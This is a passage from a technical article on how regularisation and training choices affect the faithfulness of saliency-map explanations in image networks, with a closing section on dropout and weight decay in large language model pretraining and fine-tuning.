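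An engineer can run these checks on one ordinary network, use the same method throughout the grid, and repeat the checks on the chosen network. Löffler and colleagues suggest changing the regularisation if the scores are poor.

### Why each property needs its own score

A combined score can hide conflicts between the properties it combines. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. They compared ordinary training with Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which rewards a network when flipping or cropping an image changes the image's Grad-CAM map in the same way.

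| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Images whose highest-scoring pixel is in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the attribution inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the three faithfulness scores gave conflicting results. The insertion score is the average probability the network gives the class as pixels are added to a baseline image, starting with the most important. The deletion score is the average as pixels are removed from the original image in the same order. A network that gave higher probabilities at every step would do better on insertion and worse on deletion, even if its maps were no different. This could explain the conflict, although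 the study did not test it.

A map that concentrates on the tumour may not be desirable. Earlier work showed that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the image, so a faithful map might highlight those parts. For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate, yet the map's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of images.

Akter and colleagues used one dataset, one attribution method and one random seed, so their results do not show how CGC performs in general. They also did not measure whether the maps became more consistent under flips and crops, the property that CGC directly rewards. They recommend reporting this consistency, agreement with the annotations and faithfulness separately.

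### When ordinary penalties are not enough

If no setting in the grid is good enough, there are other methods that target particular properties. Adding noise to the inputs improved recovery of the ground truth in synthetic DNA and proteins, minimising curvature made gradient maps steadier, and group penalties can remove whole inputs. The training objective can also include the explanation.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, published in July, fine-tuned image networks to use the same parts of an image after it has been flipped. Their method divides the image into 16 regions. Starting from a black image, it adds one region at a time, choosing the one that best supports the prediction, until the network gives the class a probability of at least 0.7. It then flips the image and trains the network to select the matching regions in the same order.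 The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\kappa\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}})$$

where κ sets the strength of the new terms. The ranking term adds a cost whenever a rival region scores too close to the matching one. If the required lead is 0.1 and the matching region scores 0.60, a rival at 0.55 costs 0.05 and a rival at 0.40 costs nothing. The stopping term requires the matching regions to be enough for a confident prediction. Training uses the new terms only for images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small area.

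The table gives the results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. Stability measures how much the areas selected before flipping overlap with those selected after.

| κ | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 |
| 0.01 | 93.46% | 0.29 | 0.705 |
| 0.10 | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 |
| 0.50 | 93.16% | 0.27 | 0.641 |
| 1.00 | 92.82% | 0.34 | 0.706 |

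Jiao and colleagues favour κ = 0.10, which lowers accuracy by 0.28 points. Someone who cared most about stability and could accept losing half a point of accuracy would choose κ = 0.01, which did slightly better on all three measures. However, the differences between these settings are small, and the table gives only one result for each.

The stability score should also be compared with a random baseline. The selected area shrank from 55% of the image to between 24% and 37% (the paper's figures differ), and the score penalises pairs of areas that together cover more than two-thirds of the image. Two randomly placed areas of 55% would score about 0.08, and two of 24% to 37% would score about 0.14 to 0.23. Smaller areas could therefore explain much of the rise in the score from 0.14 to 0.27. The higher insertion score is better evidence that the network itself changed.

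The share of the selected area inside the box drawn around the object rose from 0.55 to 0.68. But the corresponding share of the attribution rose only from 0.74 to 0.75 under Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based explanation method not used in the training. Anyone who trains for better explanations should therefore also test them with a method that the training did not use.

CGC did worse in the same experiments. On ViT-B/16 it lowered accuracy by one point, left stability almost unchanged and worsened both the insertion and deletion scores. Both CGC and the new method took 5.4 hours per pass through ImageNet on one graphics processor, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary training.

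### When the model is already trained

An engineer can still compare explanation methods and test them against random maps after the model is trained. Changing the network's activation functions at that stage is risky. When Mehrpanah and colleagues substituted Softplus after training, the maps became steady but accuracy fell to chance. Retraining only the final classification layer is safer and can change the maps substantially.

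Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, trained new classification layers on frozen image networks and compared two loss functions. The usual one, softmax cross-entropy, depends only on the differences between class scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 13 and 11. The final layer can therefore contain a component shared by all classes that doesn't affect the predictions but appears in the explanation maps. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so adding 10 to both scores would increase the loss.

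The researchers tested the maps by arranging images of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the positive attribution fell on the image of the class being explained. Two final layers that made identical predictions scored 65.7% and 11.9%. With LRP on ResNet-50 networks, switching to binary cross-entropy raised the score from 52% to 92% for a network pre-trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels, and from 19% to 51% for one pre-trained with CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. In three vision transformers, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

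The benefit depended on the explanation method. Grad-CAM and gradient times input improved consistently only in B-cos networks, which are designed to be interpretable. The grid test measures only one aspect of faithfulness, whether maps are specific to a class.

An L2 penalty on the final layer should also remove the shared component, as it does for the four DNA-letter weights in a linear model. An engineer could also subtract each feature's average weight across the classes, without retraining. Gairola and colleagues did not test either remedy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement either one would reproduce.

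### Large pretrained models

Developers of large language models now usually pretrain without dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* notes that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a drop rate of 0.1, while reports on more recent open models such as LLaMA do not mention dropout. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) lists a drop rate of 0 and weight decay of 0.1 with AdamW for its GPT-style models, which have 120 to 770 million parameters.

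Weight decay remains common because it stabilises training and lowers the final loss, as Apte (2026) notes in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*. Many developers have replaced AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix by the same amount in every direction. The *DeepSeek-V4* report (2026) describes using Muon with weight decay for most of the model. The main experiments on regularisation and saliency maps predate Muon, so their penalty strengths may not carry over to networks trained with it.

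The same λ can shrink the weights by different amounts, depending on how the decay changes during training. Apte proposes reducing weight decay along with the learning rate. When the learning rate is a tenth of its peak, each step then shrinks the weights only a tenth as much as standard decay would. With λ = 0.1 for both methods, a model of about 932 million parameters reached the same loss in 264,000 steps with Apte's method and 374,000 with standard decay. Developers who report λ should therefore also report the decay schedule.

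Few organisations could afford to pretrain a large model 45 times, but the same procedure can work for fine-tuning. Dropout is still useful there, because fine-tuning often repeats the same examples. *Drop Dropout* used a drop rate of 0.15 when fine-tuning BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, even for models pretrained without dropout.

Weight decay may have little effect in a short fine-tuning run. With λ = 0.1, a constant learning rate of 0.00002 and 10,000 steps, AdamW's decay shrinks a weight by only about 2% in total. An engineer would then learn very little from varying λ between 0 and 0.1, and would do better to use the runs to test drop rates, learning rates or masked inputs.

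Consistency across retraining runs is also weaker evidence after fine-tuning, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. The explanations may agree only because the networks share features from pretraining. To find out whether a conclusion depends on those features, an engineer can fine-tune a second, separately pretrained model and compare its explanations with those of the first.
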